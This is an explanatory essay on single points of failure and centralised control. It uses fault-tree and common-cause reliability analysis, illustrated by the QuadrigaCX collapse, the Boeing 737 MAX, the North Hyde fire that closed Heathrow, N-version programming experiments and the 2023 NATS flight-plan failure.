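# Single points of failure and centralised control as failure modes in engineered and sociotechnical systems

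## What counts as a failure, and two questions to ask of any critical point

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. Engineers worry about these because any component may stop working. Control is centralised when one actor or a small group can direct or halt a system without anyone else's consent. Lawyers and political theorists worry that whoever holds such control may use it in a way that the others would not accept. Both concerns arise with aircraft, power grids, payment networks and governments, and in recent years with the development of AI. One computer, office or person can be a single point of failure and also hold centralised control, so it is easy to mistake one problem for the other and fix the wrong one.

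People made that mistake about QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which Gerald Cotten co-founded in 2013. Customers sent in dollars or coins, Quadriga kept them, and each customer held a claim on Quadriga for their balance. Cotten died in India on 9 December 2018, aged 30. CoinDesk's *QuadrigaCX Owes Customers $190 Million, Court Filing Shows* describes the affidavit that his widow, Jennifer Robertson, then swore for a Nova Scotia court. She put the company's debts at about C$250 million, owed to some 115,000 users, and listed holdings of roughly 26,500 bitcoin and 430,000 ether, among other coins, which Cotten alone had handled.

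Nobody can move a coin without its private key, a secret code. According to Robertson, Cotten normally put most coins into "cold" wallets, whose keys are kept on a device with no internet connection. He had encrypted his laptop, and she could not find the password. TRT World, in *Millions in cryptocurrencies frozen after Canadian founder's death*, called him the only person with the password. Many people concluded that the money still existed but that his death had made it impossible to reach.

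Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that the court appointed to monitor the company, searched for the coins using Bitcoin's public transaction records, which show the history of any wallet whose address is known. Its *Third Report of the Monitor* (2019) traced six cold wallets that Quadriga's representatives had identified. Between April 2014 and April 2018, their combined month-end balance averaged about 124 bitcoin and peaked at about 2,776, roughly a tenth of what the affidavit listed. Someone moved out the remaining bitcoin in April 2018, eight months before Cotten's death. The firm called this work preliminary, and other wallets might still have turned up. But it had also learned of fourteen accounts under aliases, some of them apparently credited with deposits that no customer had made.

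The Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX* (2020), prepared by its enforcement staff, gives a fuller account. The staff calculated that Quadriga owed C$215 million to more than 76,000 clients when it sought protection from its creditors. Ernst & Young recovered or identified C$46 million of this, leaving a shortfall of C$169 million. Cotten had lost about C$115 million by trading against his own customers and another C$28 million by trading their assets on three other platforms. About C$2 million went on living and travel expenses and C$1 million on operating losses. The staff could not account for the remaining C$23 million because Quadriga kept no accounting ledger from 2016.

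To see how the trading losses arose, suppose Cotten credited an alias with $10,000 that did not exist and used it to buy one bitcoin from a customer. The customer could now withdraw $10,000 of real money. If the price fell to $6,000, selling the coin raised only $6,000, and Cotten took the other $4,000 from other customers' deposits. He also sold bitcoin he did not have, and lost money when the price rose.

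The staff concluded that Quadriga would most likely have collapsed even if Cotten had lived. This was their own view of the evidence, which no tribunal or court has tested, and they did not examine his encrypted devices. Still, the earlier story looks unlikely, because a lost key could account for at most the unexplained $23 million, less than a seventh of the shortfall. Customers did badly whatever the cause. Miller Thomson (2025), the law firm the court chose to represent them, records claims of about $305.66 million by May 2023 and a first payment of about 13% on each proven claim.

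So observers first saw Quadriga as a system with a missing part, and only later as one in which a single person had unchecked control. These views correspond to two questions about Cotten's position: what happens if this part stops, and what happens if the person who holds it does something the others would not accept? A sealed copy of the keys in a lawyer's safe would have addressed the first question, but the wallets would still have been empty.

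These two questions apply to a bridge, a bank's clearing computer or a head of state. Reliability engineers study how equipment breaks down, how often, and how a design can keep the loss of one part from stopping the rest. Scholars of institutions in political science, law and economics study who may decide for others, who can block them, and which rules keep them to their task. Engineers extend the question about stopping to groups of parts (cut sets), and theorists of collective decisions extend the question about the holder to groups of people (winning and blocking coalitions).

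### Faults, failures and failure modes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as anything that interacts across a boundary with other things, whether machines, programs, people or the physical world. A system's function is what its makers or users intend it to do. Its components are the parts whose interaction produces its behaviour. Each component is itself a system, and the analyst stops dividing when further detail no longer matters.

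A failure occurs when the service a system delivers stops carrying out the system's function. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong condition inside the system, and the error can cause a failure. Not every fault leads to a failure, because a fault can lie dormant for years and many errors never affect the service. At Quadriga, Cotten's invented deposits were faults. They created an error, a gap between what the company owed and what it held, which customers could not see. Rising prices and a surge of new deposits in 2017 kept the gap hidden. The failure occurred when customers asked for their money and did not get it.

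Avižienis and colleagues use the word vulnerability for an internal fault that lets something else do harm. Quadriga had an obvious one. Ernst & Young's *Fifth Report of the Monitor* (2019) found that Cotten largely directed the company's activities by himself, without the usual separation of duties. No second person had to approve a transfer or reconcile the books. Under an honest and competent owner, that gap might have stayed dormant indefinitely.

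A failure mode is a way in which a system stops doing what it is for, or does what it must not do. Avižienis and colleagues separate failures of content, where the system delivers the wrong thing, from failures of timing, where it delivers too early or too late, and from halts, where it stops delivering. They also ask whether anything warns the users. Quadriga failed in all of these ways. For years the platform's ledger recorded money that did not exist, and nothing warned the customers. Some of them took its high trading volume as a sign of safety, though Cotten was a party to about 35% of its bitcoin trading in Canadian dollars. In early 2018 withdrawals began to run weeks or months late. In January 2019 the new directors suspended the platform.

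Engineers usually look for failure modes before anything has gone wrong, using failure mode and effects analysis. For each component, they list the ways it could fail and trace the effect of each failure on the neighbouring parts and then on the whole system. Many practitioners also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The table below lists Quadriga's failure modes in hindsight. The facts come from the Ontario Securities Commission and, for the cold wallets, from Miller Thomson.

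| Component | Failure mode | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotten, sole controller of funds | Dies | New directors suspend the platform; nobody can find the keys to the cold wallets |
| Cotten, sole controller of funds | Trades and spends customers' assets | About $145 million of the shortfall |
| Bank accounts connected to Billerfy, a payment processor | The bank freezes them | $26 million out of reach from January 2018 until after Cotten's death |
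| Software controlling an ether wallet | A coding error cuts off access | More than 67,000 ether lost, worth about $10 million at 2020 prices |
| Cold wallets | Keys missing | Bitcoin that Quadriga sent there by mistake in February 2019 stays locked until December 2022 |

Quadriga did lose access to some assets, so the story of the lost keys had some basis, but those losses were far too small to explain the shortfall. The bank's freeze also gave Cotten a real problem to blame in public while he concealed a much larger one. On 16 December 2022, someone transferred the bitcoin in the cold wallets without authority. The trustee had never found the keys and denied making the transfer, so a key that its rightful holders cannot find may still be available to someone else.

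An analyst could most easily leave out the entry for Cotten's trading, because traditional analyses of this kind deal with hardware and so have no entry for embezzlement. Whether Cotten appears in the table depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues place administrators in the environment of a computing system, and they note that some authorised people lack competence or have malicious aims. Cotten is therefore outside a boundary drawn around the software and the wallets, and apart from the coding error, that equipment did what he told it to do. If the boundary is drawn around the company instead, he is its most important component. A sociotechnical system has this wider boundary because it consists of equipment together with the people, rules and organisations that run it. The question about the holder applies only within the wider boundary.

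### Robustness and fragility

A system is robust against a disturbance if it keeps performing its function when disturbed, and fragile if a modest disturbance makes it lose a large part of that function. If L(d) is the share of function lost after a disturbance of size d, then L(d) stays near zero for a robust system over the range of d that people have reason to expect. For a fragile system, L(d) is large even when d is small.

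Calling a system robust or fragile means little without naming the disturbance. A cold wallet is robust against hackers because it isn't connected to a network, but fragile against the loss of the memory stick that holds its keys. For the same reason, Avižienis and colleagues require a dependability specification to state which classes of faults and conditions of use it covers.

The death of one person is a modest disturbance for a business with more than 368,000 customer accounts, and most companies of that size outlive a chief executive. Quadriga was fragile in that respect. The fraud, however, needed no disturbance. Cotten could spend his customers' money while the platform was working normally, and making it more robust would only have let him continue for longer.

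But his conduct did make the platform more fragile. By the end of November 2016 he had sold customers 3,800 bitcoin that did not exist. Over the next thirteen months the price of a bitcoin rose from about $1,300 to about $18,000. He held an even larger bet on ether, which also rose and then lost most of its value in 2018. A properly run exchange earns fees on its customers' trades and does not need prices to move in a particular direction. Ontario Securities Commission staff judged that the company's insolvency was all but certain by November 2016, more than two years before most customers had any idea of it.

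### Failure for whom

All of these definitions depend on a system's function, which is the purpose somebody has for it. Avižienis and colleagues explicitly judge failure against that purpose rather than the written specification, because a service can meet its specification exactly and still be unacceptable to its users. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

People who need to enter a building will call a locked door a failure. If the lock has jammed, the owner will agree. If the owner locked it deliberately, the door is working as the owner intended, but the people outside still can't get in. Avižienis and colleagues use separate terms for the two situations. An outage follows from a failure, while a shutdown is an intentional halt by an authorised party. This distinction usually works well for a computer centre, because everyone agrees on who the authorised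 party is. In a power struggle, people often disagree about whether the person holding the key has that authority.

Whether Quadriga was failing depends on whose purpose it is judged by. Customers relied on the platform to keep their assets and return them on request, and by that standard it was failing well before it stopped operating. Cotten used it as a source of money. Between May 2016 and January 2018 he moved about $24 million of client money to himself, to Robertson and to lawyers handling property purchases, and he bought a yacht, a plane and several houses. The platform served that purpose quite well until 2018, when he had to put about $10 million back to keep withdrawals going.

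The customers' purpose should clearly prevail here. Quadriga had told them on its website that they could withdraw their funds at any time, they had handed over their money on that understanding, and fraud law protects them. Many cases of concentrated power, in which a few people or organisations can decide for others without an effective check, involve no such promise. A ruler who closes a parliament may not have broken anything the ruler wanted to keep, and a company that can switch off a service on which millions rely may never have promised to keep it running. Anyone who calls such power a failure therefore has to say whose purpose it defeats, and why that purpose should prevail over that of whoever is in control.

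## Single points of failure

Most systems have many parts, which can fail in many combinations, so engineers ask about groups of parts. A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure stops the system. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page in a software company's reliability manual, points out that all the components together always form a cut set, but this fact isn't useful. A cut set is minimal if the system would keep running as long as any one member of the set still worked. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member, such as a person who alone knows a password the system depends on.

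### Fault trees

Engineers find cut sets by drawing a fault tree. In lecture slides on reliability theory, Rausand (2005) traces the method to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which first used it in 1962 on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

In fault tree analysis, the analyst first defines the system's boundary and the "top event", the failure to be explained, and then works down through its causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur.

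Suppose two pumps, A and B, supply a tank with cooling water. Either pump can deliver all the water the tank needs, but the water from both runs through one valve, V. The top event is that no water reaches the tank. This happens if the valve sticks shut, or if pump A and pump B both stop. Writing "+" for OR and putting letters side by side for AND, the tree becomes

T = V + AB

The minimal cut sets are {V} and {A, B}. The set {V, A} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because the valve's failure alone is enough to make the system fail. The valve is therefore the only single point of failure.

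In so small a system anyone could see that from a sketch. The algebra becomes useful when a component turns up in several places. Let both pumps draw on one electrical supply, E. Pump A now delivers nothing if A or E fails, and likewise for pump B:

T = V + (A + E)(B + E) = V + AB + AE + EB + EE

EE reduces to E, since the supply cannot fail twice, and AE and EB drop out because E alone is enough. That leaves T = V + E + AB. The electrical supply is therefore a second single point of failure, although it appeared twice under an AND gate in the drawing and looked like half of a redundant pair. Real fault trees can have thousands of entries, and software does this reduction.

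### Series and parallel

Components are in series if the system needs all of them, and in parallel if it needs only one. If component i works with probability Rᵢ, and the components fail independently of each other, the system works with probability

- in series: R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ
- in parallel: R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

This example ignores the electrical supply and assumes that each pump fails on 5% of the occasions when it is needed, and the valve on 1%. Both pumps fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of occasions. The pair is in series with the valve, so water arrives with probability 0.9975 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9875, and the system fails on about 1.25% of occasions. The valve accounts for about four fifths of these failures, even though it fails only a fifth as often as either pump.

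| Design | Chance that no water arrives |
|---|---|
| Two pumps, one valve | 1.25% |
| Three pumps, one valve | 1.01% |
| Two pumps that never fail, one valve | 1.00% |
| Two pumps, two valves side by side | 0.26% |

Money spent on pumps cannot bring the figure below 1%, however good they are. A second valve cuts it to about a fifth.

But the second valve helps only if a valve sticks shut. If the top event is a flood that nobody can stop, either valve sticking open is now enough to cause it, so the second valve has increased the number of single points of failure from one to two. A component is a single point of failure for a particular top event, so an engineer who adds a spare has to check how it affects the other top events.

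The formulas also rely heavily on components failing independently. If the electrical supply is included again and fails on 0.2% of occasions, treating the two pumps as separate branches, each with its own supply, gives a 0.27% chance that both stop. The correct figure is 0.45%, because one power cut stops both pumps. Calculations that ignore such common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components, overstate the benefit of redundancy.

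### The rules for nuclear plants and aircraft

Where a failure could kill many people, regulators legally require designers to find and remove single points of failure. For US nuclear plants, this requirement is the single-failure criterion in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations (10 CFR 50). A single failure is an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, and any other failures resulting from that occurrence count as part of the same failure. Designers must show that the safety system would still work despite such a failure.

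Criterion 17, reproduced in What Is Nuclear's *10 CFR 50 App A*, applies this to electricity. A plant must have its own supply as well as one from the grid, and each must be able to keep the core cool if the other is not working. The plant's own supply, including its batteries, must be able to do this even "assuming a single failure". The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* therefore has reviewers check whether a plant would have enough power if it lost the grid and then one component of its own supply.

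The tank with two pumps would fail this test if the valve has to open when someone needs water. It is less clear whether it would fail if the valve is already open. The appendix distinguishes active components, which have to move or switch, from passive ones such as pipes, and a footnote describes the conditions for assuming a passive failure in a fluid system as under development. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) tried to fill this gap with *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981), a standard that is now inactive.

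The criterion ignores likelihood, so a design can pass with two pumps that each break down every month but fail because of a valve that would stick once in a million years. Aviation regulators consider both single failures and their likelihood. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions by severity and limits how often each class may occur. The probabilities below come from its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

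| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | No |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | Yes, if rare enough |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin and more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes, if rare enough |

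The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. *Section 25.1709*, the rule for aircraft wiring, likewise requires that a catastrophic condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure, but requires only that a hazardous one be extremely remote. For decades, the main rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, required only that a catastrophic condition be extremely improbable, and the principle about single failures was in the FAA's guidance. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added an explicit ban to the rule.

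The 2024 revision also deals with latent failures, those unknown to both the crew and the mechanics. If pump B seized last month and nobody noticed, {A, B} still has two members, but pump A is now a single point of failure. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA*, a training firm's account of the proposal, says the FAA calls the aircraft version "Catastrophic Single Latent Failure Plus One". Where two failures could together be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that further protection is impractical and that the catastrophe would still be remote with the hidden failure already present. This test is stricter than counting members because it takes into account how many are likely to be working on an ordinary day.

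### The Boeing 737 MAX

The ban on single failures works only if someone has recognised that a condition is catastrophic. Boeing did not recognise such a condition when it designed the 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed southeast of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft carried software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it so that the new model would handle like older 737s when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It detected a high nose using an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The 737 MAX had two vanes, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

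On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the pilots lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. The report listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor among the contributing factors, but found that the design had met the certification requirements. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and the requirements allow a single failure to cause a major condition, so one sensor was acceptable under that classification.

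The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, pull back on the control column, trim the nose up and, if necessary, cut off the electric trim motor. When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in September 2019, it found that Boeing had tested it in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off the stall warning, which shook the control column, and led to warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to identify the real problem among several alarms.

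In cut-set terms, Boeing treated a crash as requiring two failures: the sensor fails, and the pilots fail to correct the result. These failures were not independent, because the failed sensor also made the pilots more likely to fail. The probability of both was therefore higher than the very small number given by multiplying their separate probabilities.

On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The sensor's failure alone was therefore not always enough to bring the aircraft down. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS in their final report of 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The sensor was plainly a single point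 of failure for the stabiliser if the system is defined as the equipment alone. Including the crew adds a second line of defence, but Boeing had not tested it under the conditions in which it would have to work. It seems fair to count people as a backup only after such a test.

Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes and leaves MCAS off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. One faulty vane should therefore no longer cause MCAS to push the nose down. It can still disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, so each vane is now a single point of failure for the availability of MCAS. As with the second valve on the tank, the change made one top event less likely and another more likely. Here the change was clearly worthwhile, since pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

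### North Hyde and Heathrow

In March 2025 a fire at an electricity substation closed Heathrow, Europe's largest airport, for most of a day. City AM's *Heathrow ‘responded well’ to power outage despite sleeping CEO, report says* reports that the closure affected more than 200,000 passengers and cost airlines close to £100 million. Four days after the fire, a government statement in the House of Lords, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), denied that the cause was "a single point of failure" on the electricity system. Heathrow had three supply points, and the loss of one closed the airport even though the other two stayed live throughout.

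The National Energy System Operator, which balances supply and demand on Britain's grid, sets out the sequence of failures in its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025). North Hyde had three large transformers, and the UK Energy Research Centre's *Ensuring resilience* adds that any one of them could have carried the whole load. At 23:21 on 20 March, an insulated connector on transformer 3 failed and set the transformer on fire. Transformer 2, which was on standby, switched in automatically, and no customer lost power. But it joined the circuit that already fed transformer 1, which stood only metres from the fire. At 23:49, fire damage tripped transformer 1 and the shared circuit. Transformer 2, 30 metres away, was unharmed but had lost its connection to the grid, and some 71,655 customers lost power.

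Because of the shared circuit, losing transformers 1 and 3 was enough to cut the supply, so {1, 3} was a cut set. Without that circuit, the smallest cut set would be expected to include all three transformers, since each could carry the load. The fire disabled transformers 1 and 3 within half an hour.

Whether the North Hyde fire counts as a single failure depends on the definition. Britain's transmission standard requires a substation like this to keep supplying its customers after one fault, or after one fault during planned maintenance. NESO agreed that National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the transformers, had met that standard, which treats the loss of two circuits as too rare to have to cover. The definition for US nuclear plants would count everything that followed from the fire as one failure, so by that definition North Hyde did not withstand a single failure.

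The equipment also had latent faults. An oil sample from the connector in July 2018 had shown a moisture level that indicated "an imminent fault" under the company's own guidance. The company recorded the reading but did not replace the connector. The fire suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022. NESO could not establish whether a working system would have made a difference, and the company thought one probably could not have coped with such a violent failure.

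At the airport, each of the three supply points fed different terminals and systems. Heathrow kept them apart because joining them would have connected separate parts of the public grid through its own cables, and a fault outside could then have sent damaging currents through the airport. Engineers could move the load from a dead supply point to a live one, but only by hand, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. They restored power to all the terminals at 10:56 the next morning, about 11 hours after losing it, and to the rest of the network by 14:23.

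The airport's owner knew about this. It commissioned an inquiry from Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary and one of its non-executive directors. Taylor's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown* quotes her finding that the loss of one intake "would result in a suspension of operations for a significant period". She attributed this to 75 years of piecemeal development and saw no immediate fix. She also judged that closing the airport was the only reasonable decision, and that reopening earlier would have gained a couple of hours at most and saved few flights. Her seat on the board means she was not a wholly independent judge of those decisions, but NESO's timings fit her account of the technical problem.

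City AM reports that National Grid argued Heathrow had enough power all along. Both claims can be true, because enough power can reach the airport's boundary without reaching the equipment that needs it. The remaining supply points could replace the lost one, but only after half a day. More generally, a backup removes a single point of failure only if s ≤ τ, where s is the time it takes to switch to the backup and τ is the longest interruption the function can tolerate. NESO's account of the same night gives several values of s.

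| Function that North Hyde fed | Backup | Time without power | Was North Hyde a single point of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow's runways and essential safety systems | Generators at the airport | Generators started automatically | No |
| Three large data centres | Their own generators | They kept operating | No |
| About 42,000 homes and businesses | Cables from other substations | Up to an hour | Only for uses that could not wait an hour |
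| Heathrow terminals and shared systems | The airport's other two supply points | About 11 hours | Yes, for that day's flights |

The loss of North Hyde alone was a cut set for a departure from Heathrow at six in the morning, but it would not have been one for the airport's ability to operate the following week. *The Kelly Review* (Business Continuity Institute, 2025) also reports Kelly's finding that back-up power for the affected systems would have run out before the mains returned. A backup therefore has to start soon enough and last until the repair is finished.

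The choice of system boundary matters as much as the time. North Hyde's load was about 0.4% of demand across Britain, and NESO found that the wider transmission system stayed within its limits. The statement in the Lords was therefore right about the grid, but an airline at Heathrow would draw the boundary differently. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the House of Commons in July that Heathrow, not National Grid, was responsible for the resilience of the airport's internal network. That settles who should pay for the remedy, but a fault tree for the airport has to include both companies' equipment.

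Heathrow expected an uninterruptible supply at each of its three supply points, except in a few limited scenarios, so it rated losing one as a high-impact, low-probability event. It had a plan for such a loss, but the National Energy System Operator (NESO) found no evidence that the airport had ever rehearsed it. Heathrow's risk register included a ring of high-voltage cable that might have shortened the time needed to switch between supply points, but the airport had not fully explored the idea. NESO and the network companies knew that the North Hyde substation supplied Heathrow, but said they had not known how losing that supply would affect the airport, and no regulation required them to find out. NESO recommended that sites with several supply points consider automatic switching, with batteries to provide power during the switch. The Cabinet Office has been mapping such dependencies across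 thirteen sectors of critical infrastructure, but when NESO reported in June 2025 it had not yet assessed how a failure in one sector would affect the others.

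## Fragility without a single point, from shared causes and cascades

Suppose the owner of the water tank fits a second valve beside the old one and gives each pump its own electrical supply. The failure of any one component can no longer cut off the water. But if a mechanic packs both pumps with the wrong grease, both may seize the same night. An analyst who checked the components one at a time would miss this danger, because the mechanic's mistake affects two of them at once.

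If a mechanic used the wrong grease on both pumps and both failed, that would be a common-cause failure, as would losing both to one power cut. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when one pump stops and the other burns out under the extra load. Buying pumps of different makes, which take different grease, protects against the mechanic's mistake, but preventing the cascade requires spare capacity in each pump or a way to shed some of the load.

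### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure has a root cause, such as the wrong grease, and a coupling factor, which is something the components share that exposes them all to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location among the coupling factors. In their example, two pressure sensors measure through one pipe, and solids can plug the pipe so that neither sensor reads the pressure correctly. Separate pipes would prevent this, but one technician could still miscalibrate both sensors.

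Analysts who know about a shared cause and have data on it can add it to the fault tree as an event of its own. If C is such a cause, the tree for two pumps becomes

T = C + AB

C then acts as a single point of failure, although it isn't a component. Often the analysts know only that some causes will be shared, so they use one figure to cover them all. In the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, β is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from shared causes. If each of two units fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

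βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The βp term covers shared failures, and the squared term covers independent failures that coincide. If p is 0.001 and the units are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of failures are shared, βp alone is 0.0001, so both fail about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often. The table applies the model to systems that need only one working unit.

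| Number of units | System failures per million demands, β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 |

A third unit would make the system a thousand times more reliable if there were no shared causes of failure, but with shared causes it makes almost no difference. This effect is somewhat exaggerated because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. In Vesely's 1977 binomial failure rate model, the units instead undergo random shocks that some of them may survive.

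Shared causes also reduce the importance of how the units are arranged. Suppose failures stay hidden until someone tests the equipment. If λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the time between tests, Rausand and Lundteigen give these approximations for the average chance that the system will not work when needed:

- two units, either of which is enough: [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2
- three units, of which two must work: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2

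The arrangement of three units fails three times as often as the pair when β is zero. If λτ is 0.002 and β is 10%, the difference falls to about 2%, because the shared term is the same in both formulas and far larger than the other. Testing twice as often would halve the shared term.

These results depend heavily on β, which is hard to measure. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, estimates β with a 37-question checklist. The checklist gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that decide whether to act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the action. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. Since βp accounts for nearly all of the system's failures, a tenfold uncertainty about β becomes a tenfold uncertainty about how often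 the system fails.

### Programs written independently

Two computers with the same design share its faults, even if they are in separate rooms. To reduce this risk, N-version programming has several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail in the same run about three times in a million.

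Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program they had thoroughly checked.

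Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher probably did not cause them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

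By their counts, a version failed on average in about 700 of the million cases, and a pair chosen at random would have failed together in about 13. That gives a beta factor (β) of just under 2%, compared with 100% for two copies of the same program. Diversity therefore removed most of the shared failures, but far from all of them.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three that vote, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that diverse versions are useless. The voting system was much more reliable than a single program, but anyone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated its reliability.

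Knight and Leveson's main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who later co-wrote the taxonomy of dependable computing, and several of his former students. They argued that a stricter development process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that none of these critics' experiments had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written with methods close to those the critics recommended, which had also rejected independence. In that study, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Knight and Leveson seem to have had the better evidence on the narrow question of statistical independence. Their experiment gives less guidance on the size of the effect in industry, because the programs had at most 1,004 lines and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees.

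Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability the most critical systems require. The billion flight hours in the FAA's limit for catastrophic conditions amount to more than 100,000 years of running time.

Diversity works best where a disagreement can trigger a safe response. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings, and if their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways set signals to red when two programs disagreed. Cost has always discouraged wider use. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again because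 language models write code cheaply, although versions written by similar models may well share mistakes.

### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan stopped both the primary and backup flight-plan computers at NATS (En Route), which manages flights over the UK. The computers were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on identical hardware. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel the regulator appointed, explains how the failure happened.

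The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, met the international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, added extra waypoints, as it normally does, and sent the plan on. NERL's software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. After identifying the entry point, it searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected two waypoints that Eurocontrol had added, then reached Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained the code DVL, but there it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The software treated the two as the same waypoint, so it placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

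The primary computer then disconnected itself, as designed, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so at busy times. NERL and Eurocontrol limited flights to what controllers could handle, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* gives an estimate that 300,000 people had flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by over three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million.

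The backup's design also lengthened the repair. A plan left the queue only when a computer had finished processing it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front and stopped the computers each time engineers reconnected them. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. More than four hours passed before anyone asked the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help. The company estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

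The separate rooms and power supplies had removed some of the coupling factors, but the computers still shared their software and their input. For a fault of this kind, β is 1 because whatever stops one computer will stop the other. NERL and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures, and it may have been adequate for those.

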